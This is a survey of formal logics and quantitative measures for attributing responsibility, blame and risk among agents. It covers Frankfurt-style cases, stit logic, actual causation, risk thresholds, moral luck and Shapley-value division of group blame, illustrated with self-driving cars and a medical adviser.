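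Other critics, including the philosophers David Widerker and Robert Kane, raise a dilemma. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, the example assumes a form of determinism that many defenders of the principle think rules out responsibility. If it does not, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving the sign. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example meant to avoid these objections, but philosophers still disagree about whether any such example succeeds.

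Some defenders restrict the principle to ordinary circumstances, where nobody like Black is waiting to intervene. This restriction may not help much with machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) mentions a driving lesson in a car with dual controls, where the learner steers right and the instructor would have steered right if the learner had not. Any vehicle with an automatic override can produce the same situation.

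The formal definitions differ on whether Jones is responsible. Parker and colleagues hold the other agents' plans fixed, and a plan is just a list of actions. Black in fact did nothing, and if he still does nothing, Jones can avoid the outcome by deciding otherwise, so Jones is passively responsible. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) instead hold the others' strategies fixed when they define causal responsibility. Black's strategy is to step in if Jones wavers, so Jones could not have changed the outcome and is not causally responsible on his own.

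Baier and colleagues accept this kind of result. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a client's coffee. An assassin, who is an old friend of the bodyguard, adds poison only because he saw the antidote go in. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, so the bodyguard is not causally responsible for the client's survival.

If Black is a device built into the model rather than an agent, the outcome is inevitable, and under Parker and colleagues' definitions Jones is not responsible for it in any sense. Counting a safety override as part of the environment therefore gives a different answer from counting it as an agent.

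The principle must also account for earlier choices. The encyclopedia describes Tom, who becomes violent when drunk and could not stop himself from punching someone. He is still responsible because he could have stopped himself from drinking. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) allows for this in its definition, which considers whether a group could have prevented the outcome from any state in the history. Under this definition, a car that arrives too fast to stop is responsible for the crash if it could have slowed down a hundred metres earlier. The paper also discusses a case it credits to Frankfurt, in which medication makes someone shoot another person, and concludes that the shooter is not responsible. But the medication causes that act, whereas Jones's case is difficult because nothing forces him.

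### Knowing how to prevent it

Under every definition so far, the person facing the locked safe may be responsible for its staying shut, despite not knowing the code.

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, describe a similar problem. A truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction, and the driver of a car sees its flashing lights. She can slow down or speed up. If the truck is going slowly, speeding up avoids a collision and slowing down causes one. If it is going fast, the reverse holds. She can't judge its speed, slows down, and the two collide. She knew that one of her two actions would prevent a collision, but she didn't know which. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would find her responsible.

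The difference lies in the order of two phrases. Among the states that the driver cannot tell apart,

for every state, some action prevents the collision in that state

is true, but

some action prevents the collision in every state

is false. Naumov and Tao require the second statement. A group is to blame only if the outcome happened and one combination of its members' actions would have prevented it in every starting state that the group could not distinguish from the actual one. If a self-driving car receives a radio message with the truck's exact speed, it can distinguish the two states. It is then to blame if it slows down when it should have sped up.

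At the junction with perfect brakes, knowledge often makes no difference. Even if car 1 does not know whether car 2 has already crossed, it knows that braking will prevent a crash.

Analysing longer interactions requires the idea of a uniform strategy, which prescribes the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. For someone who doesn't know the code, "type 4711" is a uniform strategy, but "type the right code" is not, because it means different digits in different states. Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold a group responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the history, it had a uniform strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever the others did, and no smaller group had one.

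They apply this to an example in which four leaders, N, E, W and S, each put a pill into a king's wine. N's pill holds 1 gram of a poison and E's holds 3. W and S come later and do not know what is already in the cup. Their pills hold 3 and 5 grams of an antidote that neutralises the poison gram for gram but is just as deadly by itself. If 4 grams of either substance are left over, the king will die. Together the pills contain 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, so 4 grams of antidote are left over and kill him.

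No leader could have saved him alone. W and S could have saved him together if W had added his pill and S had kept his. This would have worked whatever N and E did earlier, since it always leaves less than 4 grams of either substance. N and W could not have guaranteed his survival, because what they should do depends on what E and S do. The responsible groups are W with S, N with S, E with S, and the trio of N, E and W.

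This definition has a weakness that the poisoning example does not expose. It requires the uniform strategy to succeed only from the state the agents were actually in. If the safe's code happens to be 4711, then "type 4711" is a uniform strategy that would have opened it, so a person who doesn't know the code is responsible for failing to guess it. Uniformity prevents an agent from using information it lacks, but the agent may still not know that the strategy will work. For what they call strategic responsibility, Baier and colleagues solve this problem by requiring the strategy to succeed from every state that the group cannot tell apart from the actual one, as Naumov and Tao do.

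This stricter requirement changes the result for the ten marksmen, one of whom unknowingly has the live bullet. That marksman is causally but not strategically responsible for the prisoner's death, because as far as he knew, holding his fire might not have saved the prisoner. Only the ten together knew how to keep the prisoner alive.

A group's responsibility also depends on whose knowledge counts. Naumov and Tao pool what the members know. If one person knows the code and another is standing at the safe, the two count as knowing how to open it, even if they have never met. Baier and colleagues also let a group share its knowledge. This is reasonable for a team of robots with a working radio link but seems too demanding for strangers, and the definitions do not require that the members could have talked to each other.

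Knowledge can also matter for active responsibility. Suppose car 1 drives on without knowing that car 2 has already gone. Car 1 is actively responsible for crossing safely because its action guarantees that outcome, but it does not know that its action does so. Parker and colleagues therefore define an "agentive" form of active responsibility, in which the agent's plan must guarantee the outcome from every starting state that the agent considers possible. They need no agentive form of passive responsibility, because they require only that the agent considered the outcome possible, and an agent always considers the actual state possible.

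### Being 90 per cent sure

In all these logics, an agent knows something if it is true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. If it is false in even one of those states, however unlikely that state is, the agent does not know it.

Suppose that the driver facing the runaway truck is 90 per cent sure that it is going slowly. Speeding up then carries a 0.1 risk of a collision and slowing down a 0.9 risk, but she slows down. Her choice makes a collision more likely by 0.8, so her blameworthiness by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is 0.8 if speeding up had no other drawback for her. Under Naumov and Tao's definition she is not to blame, because she did not know the truck's speed. Their definition gives the same verdict for a driver who thinks the two speeds equally likely, whose blameworthiness by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is 0.

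Parker and colleagues would prefer to call an agent passively responsible, in the agentive sense, only if the outcome was reasonably likely from its point of view. Their model has no probabilities, so they can require only that the outcome was possible. As a result, a car that ignored a one-in-a-million danger is as responsible as one that ignored a 50% danger.

Counting any belief above 90 per cent as knowledge would not fix this, because in these logics what an agent knows must be true, and a 90 per cent belief can be false. The threshold also breaks an axiom that Naumov and Tao use, under which an agent that knows both A and that A implies B also knows B. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of A and 90 per cent sure of the implication may be only 80 per cent sure of B, and a few more steps of reasoning could leave it with hardly any confidence.

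Adding chance to the model is not enough either. Baier and colleagues include random events with stated probabilities, but they count a group as strategically responsible only if it could have avoided the outcome in every case, so the sizes of those probabilities make no difference. Mu and Najib point out that work using concurrent games with knowledge to allocate responsibility assumes a deterministic world.

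### Causing, knowing and intending

Stit logics, short for "seeing to it that", describe what an agent's choice guarantees. In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) treat causing, knowing and intending as separate layers of responsibility, each with an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions.

| Layer | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|
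| Causal | The agent saw to it that the outcome happened | The outcome happened and the agent did not see to it that it didn't |
| Informational | The agent knowingly saw to it | The outcome happened and the agent knowingly refrained from preventing it |
| Motivational | The agent intentionally saw to it | The outcome happened and the agent intentionally refrained from preventing it |

The passive forms are much weaker than Parker and colleagues' notion because they do not require that the agent could have prevented the outcome. For example, if the definitions are read literally, everyone is passively responsible for the sunrise. Active responsibility also implies passive responsibility here, but not in Parker and colleagues' model, where two cars that both brake are each actively but not passively responsible for the absence of a crash.

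Ramírez Abarca and Broersen account for blame by adding obligations to these forms. An agent ought to bring something about if all of its best actions would do so, and it is to blame only if it failed to bring about something it ought to have. No action prevents the sunrise, so nobody is obliged to prevent it and nobody is to blame for it.

They distinguish four degrees of blame. Blame is lowest if the agent neither knowingly nor intentionally failed to do what it ought to have done. It is low if the failure was intentional but not knowing, middling if it was knowing but not intentional, and highest if it was both. Suppose both cars drive on and crash, and car 2 ought to have prevented this. Car 2 knew that it was not ruling out a crash, but it was aiming to save time, so its blame is middling. In this ranking, knowledge adds more blame than intention does, which is open to dispute. Someone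 who tries to cause harm without knowing whether the attempt will work gets less blame than someone who knowingly lets harm happen as a side effect.

In this logic, the modeller also specifies each agent's intentions, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner infer them from what the agent would have done if the effects had already been settled.

The logic comes closer than the others to representing belief, because every agent has a probability distribution. However, an agent "believes" something only if it gives it probability 1, so no formula can state that car 1 is 90 per cent sure that car 2 has gone. Lower probabilities do affect one kind of obligation, the obligation to choose the action with the best expected value. A car's duty to brake can therefore depend on its being 90 per cent sure, although the logic cannot express that belief.

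### Who actually caused it

Strategic definitions compare what agents could have done, which can hide what they did. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2026), Karimian, Khan and Lespérance added a separate account of actual causation. They use a formal language for describing how the agents' joint moves change the world.

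The method works backwards from an outcome to its causes. The direct cause is the joint move that made the outcome true, provided that nothing later undid it. An earlier joint move is also a cause if it made the later move possible or gave the later move its effect. Within each joint move, the method then replaces individual moves with waiting to find the smallest sets of moves that would still have been enough.

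In one of their examples, Suzy has small stones and needs two throws to break a bottle, while Billy needs only one. Both pick up their stones. Suzy throws at the second step and again at the third, which breaks the bottle, and Billy throws at the fourth. The chain of causes is Suzy picking up her stones and throwing them. Billy's throw is not part of any chain, because the bottle was already broken. Philosophers call it preemption when one event brings about an effect before another can.

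Parker and colleagues' definitions do not distinguish between the two throwers. Each followed a plan that guaranteed the bottle would break, so both are actively responsible. Neither is passively responsible, because neither alone could have saved the bottle. The NESS test does not distinguish them either, since Billy's throw was sufficient by itself.

Baier and colleagues think it is correct to treat the throwers alike. They compare the throwers to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, each unaware of the other. They would hold both assassins responsible, even if physics determines which bullet arrives first. The disagreement may partly be about the purpose of judging responsibility. Whoever has to pay for the bottle will care whose stone broke it, but it is less clear why Billy's bad timing should make his conduct any better.

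Karimian and colleagues define a combined form of responsibility that requires both strategic responsibility and causation, and illustrate it with an attempted murder. Two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink, and a waiter serves it. If she had not served it, one of the killers would have. A guard could have stopped the drink from reaching the victim but did nothing.

| | Actual cause | Passively responsible | Combined |
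|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

The combined form correctly identifies the killers in a murder inquiry. It also clears the guard, because doing nothing never counts as an actual cause in this account. That seems too lenient for someone whose job is to intervene. A traffic officer at the junction who could have waved car 2 down but stood still would be cleared for the same reason. The cars could not be cleared this way, because the model requires that waiting has no effects, so driving on has to count as a move.

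Karimian and colleagues also assume that every agent sees the current state and all past moves. They leave knowledge and intention to future work, so a waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink escapes combined responsibility only because a killer was ready to serve it himself, not because the waiter was unaware of the poison.

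## Responsibility for taking a risk

If agents are responsible only for outcomes they had a sure way to prevent, nobody is responsible for a crash on ice, because no driver could be certain of avoiding it. Gladyshev and colleagues instead hold agents responsible for the risk they create, whether or not harm follows.

### When no action is safe

In one example, an automated medical adviser has to choose a treatment for a patient who has a 60 per cent chance of dying if untreated. Treatment A lowers the chance to 55 per cent, B to 30 per cent and C to 10 per cent.

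Under the usual strategic test, the adviser is responsible for a death only if it knew a sure way to prevent it. Even treatment C leaves a 10 per cent chance of death, so the adviser is not responsible under this test whichever treatment it prescribes, even if it chose A for no reason. Gladyshev and colleagues, however, think it reasonable to blame the adviser for choosing A or B.

The other example shows that the same test can be too strict. A self-driving car on a highway has a 0.001 per cent risk of an accident if it keeps to its current speed, 0.005 per cent if it speeds up, and no risk if it stops at a parking lot. (The formal model uses 0.001 and 0.005, which are a hundred times larger. Only the order of the risks affects the results.) If the car keeps to its speed and has an accident, it is responsible, because it could have parked. If it speeds up and nothing happens, it is not responsible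 for anything.

### A limit, the safest option, or no increase

*Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) defines responsibility using a fixed limit on the acceptable probability of an outcome. A group is responsible for exceeding the limit if the probability is above it, the group had a strategy that would have kept the probability at or below it whatever the others did, and no smaller group had such a strategy. In the paper's example, Alice is leaving a party. She has a 0.01 chance of an accident if she takes a taxi and a 0.05 chance if she drives home drunk, and the limit is 0.02. She is responsible for exceeding the limit if she drives, even if she gets home safely, but not if she takes the taxi and it crashes. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* (2025) develops the same idea for games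 in which the agents act only once.

A stricter limit can remove an agent's responsibility. Suppose the adviser prescribes B and the hospital's limit is 20 per cent. The adviser is responsible, because C would have met the limit. If the hospital tightens the limit to 5 per cent, no treatment meets it, so the adviser is not responsible whichever treatment it prescribes, even A.

In their 2026 paper, Gladyshev and colleagues object that laws against endangering people do not usually specify a probability. They add two definitions that need no fixed limit:

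- A group is responsible for not choosing the safest option if it could have made sure that the risk was lower than it turned out to be.
- A group is responsible for increasing the risk if the risk is higher than it was before the group acted, and the group could have kept it from rising.

Both definitions also require that no smaller group could have done the same. The table compares their results, using a limit of 20 per cent for the treatments and 0.001 per cent for the car.

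| Choice | Risk | Usual test | Exceeded the limit | Not the safest option | Increased the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | no | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | no | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no | no | no |
| Keep to current speed | 0.001% | only after an accident | no | yes | no |
| Speed up | 0.005% | only after an accident | yes | yes | yes |
| Park | 0 | no | no | no | no |

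Neither of the newer definitions suits both examples. Under the safest-option definition, every car that moves is at fault, because the disadvantages of parking aren't taken into account. Under the increased-risk definition, an adviser that prescribes A when C is available is not at fault, because 55 per cent is still an improvement on 60. Under the same definition, a car is responsible when it speeds up but not for then staying at the higher speed, because that adds no further risk.

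Gladyshev and colleagues consider the logic their main contribution and do not claim that one definition is right everywhere. They show that the logic can express variants, including one that tolerates a margin of risk above the safest option. With a margin of 25 percentage points, for example, the adviser would be responsible for choosing A, which is 45 points riskier than C, but not for choosing B, which is 20 points riskier.

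### How the logic represents a risk

In a stochastic game, each action has probabilities for the next state. Gladyshev and colleagues instead attach probabilities to the state reached, giving the chance that the last joint action would have led to that state or to each of the others it could have produced. If the adviser prescribes A, the patient either lives or dies, and the chance of death is recorded as 0.55 in both resulting states.

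A single state can therefore record both what happened and what might have happened, for example that the patient is alive and that the chance of death was 0.55. Judging a near miss requires both facts. Each state also has at most one predecessor, so it is always clear which situation the agents were in when they chose. In an ordinary stochastic game, several states may lead to the current one, so it may be unclear what the agents could have done. Unfolding a stochastic game into a tree with a fixed number of steps turns it into a model of this kind.

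The starting state poses a problem because no earlier action led to it. Gladyshev and colleagues pair it with a state in which the patient is dead, and give that state probability 0.6. But the 60 per cent in the example is the forecast risk of death without treatment, not the chance that the patient could already have died. The increased-risk definition compares this forecast with the risk after treatment, so its results depend on what the modeller assumes would happen if nobody acted.

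The logic builds its definitions from four kinds of statement:

- Pr(φ) ≥ α means that the probability of φ is at least α.
- [δ_G]φ means that φ is true after the members of group G perform the actions δ_G, whatever the other agents do and however chance turns out.
- Yφ means that φ was true at the previous step. The Y stands for "yesterday".
- K_i φ means that agent i knows φ. E_G φ means that every member of G knows it.

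A group G is responsible for not choosing the safest option with respect to φ if

∃r ( Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y( ∃δ_G E_G [δ_G] Pr(φ) < r ∧ ∀H⊂G ¬∃δ_H E_H [δ_H] Pr(φ) < r ) ).

In words, the risk is now at least some number r, the members of G all knew of joint actions that would have brought it below r, and no smaller group H was in that position.

In the example state, the adviser prescribed A and the patient survived. Here φ is "the patient dies" and G contains only the adviser.

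1. Choose r = 0.55. The probability of death recorded in this state is 0.55, so Pr(φ) ≥ r is true even though the patient is alive.
2. The operator Y takes us back to the state in which the adviser made its choice.
3. From there, C leads to one state in which the patient lives and one in which the patient dies. Both record a risk of 0.1, which is below 0.55, and the adviser knows this.
4. The only smaller group is the empty one, which chooses nothing. Without any choice by the adviser, A remains possible, so the empty group cannot ensure a risk below 0.55.

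Every part is true, so the adviser is responsible. The same reasoning applies to B with r = 0.3. If the adviser chose C, r can be at most 0.1, and no treatment brings the risk below 0.1, so the adviser is not responsible.

For increased risk, r has to equal the risk at the previous step:

A group G is responsible for taking a risk of φ if the probability of φ is higher now than it was one step earlier, G had a joint strategy at that earlier step that every member knew would keep the probability from rising, and no proper subgroup H of G had such a strategy. If Y means "at the previous step", E_G means "everyone in G knows that", and [δ_G] means "after G follows strategy δ_G", this condition can be written as ∃r ( Pr(φ) > r ∧ Y( Pr(φ) = r ∧ ∃δ_G E_G [δ_G] Pr(φ) ≤ r ∧ ∀H⊂G ¬∃δ_H E_H [δ_H] Pr(φ) ≤ r ) ).

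Both formulas compare the probability of the same event in different states, which almost no other probability logic can do. Gladyshev and colleagues allow only a finite list of probabilities, fixed in advance, so "for some r" can be written out as a long "or" over the listed values. They point out that drug leaflets also use a few categories, such as "fewer than 1 in 1000". But rounding can hide a difference. If a modeller rounded 0.12 and 0.2 to the same value, driving on beside a braking car would count as no riskier than braking.

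These formulas refer to one step back. A formula that uses Y twice refers to two steps back, for instance to express that a car could have slowed down earlier. The logic cannot express "at some point in the past" without fixing the number of steps.

### Risk at the icy junction

Gladyshev and colleagues' definition of the safest option applies directly to Mu and Najib's junction, although they do not discuss that example. By braking, car 1 can keep the chance of a crash to 0.2 or less whatever car 2 does, while car 2 alone can only keep it to 0.6 or less. Together they can reduce it to 0.12.

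| What the cars do | Chance of a crash | Responsible for not choosing the safest option |
|---|---|---|
| Both brake | 0.12 | nobody |
| Car 1 brakes, car 2 drives on | 0.2 | the pair |
| Car 1 drives on, car 2 brakes | 0.6 | car 1, and the pair |
| Both drive on | 1 | car 1, car 2, and the pair |

In the equilibrium, shown in the second row, car 2 could have lowered the risk by braking. It is not responsible on its own, however, because car 1 might not have braked, and the risk would then have been 0.6. The two cars are responsible as a pair, even though car 1 braked. If we held car 1's action fixed, as Parker and colleagues do for passive responsibility, only car 2 could have reduced the risk.

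### Risks that come to nothing

Two states that could have resulted from the same joint action have the same past and the same recorded risk. All three risk-based definitions therefore assign the same responsibility in both, so responsibility doesn't depend on outcomes such as whether the patient lived or whether the cars crashed. Philosophers have long argued about whether it should.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who forgot to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver hits a child, because only that driver has a child in the way. Under the control principle, we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. Neither driver controlled whether a child was there, so by this principle they are equally to blame. Yet most of us would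 place more blame on the driver who hit the child. Moral luck, a term introduced by Bernard Williams, occurs when it is correct to judge someone for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control.

Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that luck often affects how blameworthy people are. Enoch and Marmor's *The case against moral luck* (2007) argues against this view. Those who reject moral luck have to explain why we react so differently to the two drivers. A common explanation is that we rarely know how careless someone was, and a bad outcome is evidence that they were more careless than we would otherwise have thought.

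Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery lend this some support. Participants who compared two cases differing only in outcome tended to judge the agents equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one case assigned more blame when the outcome was more harmful, almost entirely because they also judged the agent more negligent. In Gladyshev and colleagues' models the risk is already known, so a crash provides no further evidence about it, and the models are correct to ignore the outcome if the explanation is right.

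Michael Zimmerman offers a compromise: someone whose attempt to cause harm succeeds is responsible for more things than someone whose identical attempt fails, but not to a greater degree. We can make a similar distinction in the logic. If two cars are equally reckless and only one crashes, both are responsible for creating the risk, and we can record separately that harm happened only in the case of the crash.

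Many opponents of moral luck accept that a driver who kills a child should feel worse than one who was merely careless. The legal philosopher Michael Moore replies that accepting this greater self-blame as appropriate leaves them no good reason to deny moral luck. Henning Jensen argues that blaming everyone who takes a risk would demand such a high standard of care that we might be unable to function as moral agents. This objection is a serious problem for the safest-option definition, under which a car does wrong by keeping to its normal speed.

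The law is divided too. In the United States, murder generally carries a heavier punishment than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, an influential proposal for criminal law, recommends punishing at least some attempts as severely as the completed crimes. Many countries also make it an offence to endanger someone, for example by leaving a very young child alone at home, even if no harm results.

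Ignoring outcomes does not remove all luck. At the junction, car 2 performs the same action in the second and fourth rows of the table, but it is responsible on its own only in the fourth, where car 1 also drives on. Car 2 has no control over what car 1 does. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that excluding luck consistently would leave almost nothing to judge, because luck also affects our circumstances and characters. A defender of the risk-based definitions can accept this and still think it worth removing luck in outcomes, but they need a reason beyond the control principle.

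### Whose probability counts

The probabilities in Gladyshev and colleagues' models describe the world, so an agent can't reduce its responsibility by believing that it drives well when drunk. The models represent the agent's knowledge separately, without probabilities. The verdict on the agent's responsibility can therefore depend on whether the modeller treats an uncertainty as chance or as ignorance.

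Suppose car 1 is 90 per cent sure that car 2 has already left the junction, and drives on. If car 2 has gone, the risk is 0 and car 1 is not responsible for any risk. If car 2 is still there and also drives on, the risk is 1, and car 1 is responsible because it knew that braking would have kept the risk to 0.2 or less. Car 1 had the same evidence and made the same choice in both cases, so a measure based on its beliefs would treat them alike. This logic would also treat them alike if the modeller represented car 2's departure as a chance event, since driving on would then carry a risk of 0.1 and braking at most 0.02.

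Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, consider a similar case in which someone shoots at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded. They argue that the shooter should be fully responsible even if the gun was not loaded, because for all the shooter knew, the shot could have killed the prisoner. They also use objective chances instead of agents' beliefs, but do not let an agent escape responsibility because of a settled fact it did not know.

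They are equally strict about other people's choices. They hold that agents have free will, so beliefs about what others will do cannot justify an action. Expecting car 1 to brake would not excuse car 2. Gladyshev and colleagues' definition also makes no use of predictions about other agents, but this can help car 2. In the equilibrium, car 2 is not individually responsible, because car 1 might not have braked.

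A further gap in Gladyshev and colleagues' knowledge condition is that the agent must know that a safer option would have kept the risk below r, but need not know how risky its own choice was. The adviser might know that C's risk is 10 per cent but not whether A's is 5 or 55 per cent. If it chooses A and the true figure is 55, it is responsible, although for all it knew A was the safer treatment. One could reply that it should have chosen the treatment whose risk it knew. But Beckers requires some awareness of an action's possible moral consequences, and it is not obvious that awareness of a 5 per cent possibility and awareness of a 55 per cent one should count as the same kind.

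The condition can also excuse too much. Suppose a patient might have an allergy that makes C fatal, and the adviser has no way to test for it. The adviser does not know that C is safer than B, so it is not responsible for prescribing B, whether the chance of the allergy is one in two or one in a million. If the modeller instead included a one-in-a-million chance of the allergy in C's risk, that risk would still be almost exactly 10 per cent, and the adviser would be responsible for prescribing B.

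## How much responsibility each agent bears

When only car 1 brakes at the icy junction, Gladyshev and colleagues' safest-option definition makes the two cars responsible as a pair, but it does not determine each car's share. A court dividing damages between two drivers needs a number for each, as does a designer who wants to penalise agents in proportion to their responsibility. Some researchers get these numbers by calculating the proportion of possible courses of events that fit a yes-or-no definition. Others calculate a total for the group and divide it among the members.

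### Degrees of active and passive responsibility

Mu and colleagues turn the active and passive responsibility of Parker and colleagues into ratios. The agents' strategies give every course of events a probability. For an agent that performed certain actions as part of a joint plan,

active degree = P(the agent performs those actions and the outcome happens) / P(the outcome happens)

passive degree = P(the others perform their planned actions and the outcome does not happen) / P(the outcome does not happen).

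The active degree is 0 if nobody could have avoided the outcome, and the passive degree is 0 if the agents could not have brought it about.

In their example, someone repeatedly throws a ball to two agents, and each agent either tries to catch it or skips. If both try to catch it, they collide. Suppose that each skips with probability x, and that both have just tried to catch the ball. To find agent 1's passive degree, we keep agent 2's attempt fixed. Agent 1 then avoids the collision by skipping, and the probability that agent 1 skips while agent 2 tries to catch is x(1 − x). The probability of no collision at all is 1 − (1 − x)², or x(2 − x). Agent 1's passive degree is therefore

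x(1 − x) / x(2 − x) = (1 − x)/(2 − x).

The paper instead prints x(1 − x)/(1 − x + x²), whose denominator includes the probability of a collision and leaves out the probability that only agent 2 skips. Both expressions equal 1/3 when x is 1/2, but when x is 0.1, the definition gives 0.47 and the printed formula gives 0.10.

Even the corrected formula gives odd results. Agent 1 could always have prevented the collision by skipping, but its passive degree never exceeds 1/2 and approaches 0 as x approaches 1. When both agents nearly always skip, they avoid most collisions by both skipping, so agent 1 skips alone in only a small share of the cases without a collision. It is hard to see why a collision between two usually cautious agents should leave each of them less responsible. If both agents always try to catch the ball, a collision is certain and the formula divides zero by zero.

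A more basic problem is that the active degree measures how often the agent had performed the action when the outcome happened, while active responsibility depends on how surely the outcome happens when the agent performs the action. Agent 1 has tried to catch the ball in every collision, so its active degree for a collision is 1. But under Parker and colleagues' definition it is not actively responsible at all, because agent 2 might skip and so agent 1 cannot force a collision.

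The same ratios apply to the icy junction. Suppose each car tosses a fair coin to decide whether to brake, which makes the probability of a crash 0.48, and both end up driving on. Car 1 drives on and crashes with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so its active degree is 0.4/0.48, or about 0.83. Car 2's is about 0.63. Their passive degrees are about 0.38 and 0.19. The active degrees depend on how we read "avoidable". Mu and colleagues' algorithm requires only that some course of events avoids the crash. Their formal semantics requires a joint plan that is certain to avoid it. No such plan exists on ice, so both active degrees would be 0.

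### Counting, probability and entropy

Mu and Oren (2024), in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, define similar ratios for contributive responsibility as well, and compare three ways of measuring a set of histories, meaning possible courses of events:

- The proportional measure counts the histories.
- The probabilistic measure adds up their probabilities.
- The entropy measure is the rate at which the number of histories grows as the interaction gets longer. If there are m histories of n steps, it is log₂(1 + m)/n, in the limit of large n. A value of 1 means that the number of histories doubles with every step.

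They introduce entropy to address a difficulty with long interactions, which they illustrate with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, so there are four joint actions per round and the entropy of the whole game is log₂ 4 = 2. If the agents must make the same choice as each other in every round, two joint actions remain and the entropy is 1. If they only have to make different choices at least once in every 100 rounds, the entropy is about 1.99. The second task is far easier, yet if both agents choose by tossing coins, the probability of success approaches 0 for both tasks as the number of rounds grows. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) gives the same argument more briefly.

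The argument works only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. After 20 rounds, the probability of having matched every time is about one in a million, whereas success at the easier task stays almost certain until the number of rounds is close to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Outcomes in these logics have deadlines, so ordinary probabilities would distinguish the two tasks. Entropy also ignores how likely each history is.

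The table gives agent 1's degrees of responsibility in three of Mu and Oren's examples. In the first row, each agent cooperates with probability 3/4, and agent 1 defects in the round in which agent 2 cooperates. In the other two rows, each agent cooperates with probability 1/2.

| Outcome | Kind of responsibility | Proportional | Probabilistic | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 cooperates at least once in t rounds | active | 1/2 | 1/4 | rises towards 1 as t grows |
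| Both cooperate in the same round at least once in t rounds | passive | 1/3 | 1/3 | rises from 1/2 towards 1 |
| Both make the same choice in all t rounds | contributive | 1/2ᵗ | 1/2ᵗ | falls in proportion to 1/t |

The first row shows the weakness of the active ratio again. Agent 1 has no influence on whether agent 2 cooperates, but all three measures assign agent 1 partial responsibility. The probabilistic value of 1/4 is the probability that agent 1 defects.

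In the second row, mutual cooperation becomes harder to avoid as the number of rounds grows, and the entropy measure of agent 1's passive responsibility rises. Mu and Oren find this intuitive, but it seems backwards for a measure of failure to prevent something, since we usually blame people less for what was hard to prevent. The third row is better evidence for the entropy measure. Over 20 rounds, the probabilistic value falls to about one in a million, too small to be of much use, while the entropy value is still a twentieth of what it was after one round.

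Mu and Oren's two papers also use different denominators for the proportional measure of active responsibility. The 2024 version divides by the number of histories in which the outcome happens. The 2026 version divides by the number in which the outcome happens and the agent acts as planned, plus the number in which it doesn't happen. For a single round of the first example, this changes the value from 1/2 to 1/3.

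Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of changes needed to make its act decisive. When agents act many times, these can include changes to the same agent's other actions. An agent that would have gone on to make more mistakes therefore needs more changes and gets a lower degree. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes a definition that removes this advantage for agents that act over many steps and each see only part of the situation.

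### Dividing a group's blame

The ratios above measure each agent separately, so they need not add up across agents. Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the blame of the group as a whole. They keep Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, a drop in probability discounted by cost, but replace the alternative act with anything the group could have done by coordinating. The 100 fishermen, for example, could have lobbied for a limit on catches, installed sensors to monitor each boat, or gone on an outing together to build a sense of shared responsibility. Each option has a cost and would have changed the probability that the fish die out. The group's blame is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

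Coordination can be so costly that no one in a group is to blame for failing to coordinate. A group of fishermen has a degree of blame close to 0 if no two of them speak the same language, but it may be high if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing. Friedenberg and Halpern think it may be prohibitively difficult to model how a group reaches an agreement, so the modeller has to supply the cost of each possible result directly.

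They then set three requirements for dividing this blame. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. And if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as it does in another, its share in the first scenario must be at least as large. The economist Peyton Young had proved that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. To calculate an agent's Shapley value, we let the agents join the group one at a time, note how much the group's blame rises when that agent joins, and average this over all the orders in which they could join.

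Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a committee of seven voting on a bill that needs four votes. Five members, including member 1, vote no, and the bill fails. Member 1 believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could raise these chances by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that she could change her own vote at a further cost of 2,000.

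If all seven apply pressure, each of the other six becomes 95 per cent likely to vote yes. The probability that the bill fails drops by 0.453, at a cost of 700. The published results imply that N is about 5,000, so the group's blame is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000, or about 0.39. Member 1's share of this is 0.073. The table shows how the results change with a member's beliefs, costs and vote.

| Difference from member 1 | Group's blame | Member's share |
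|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3n percentage points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others have only a 40 per cent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

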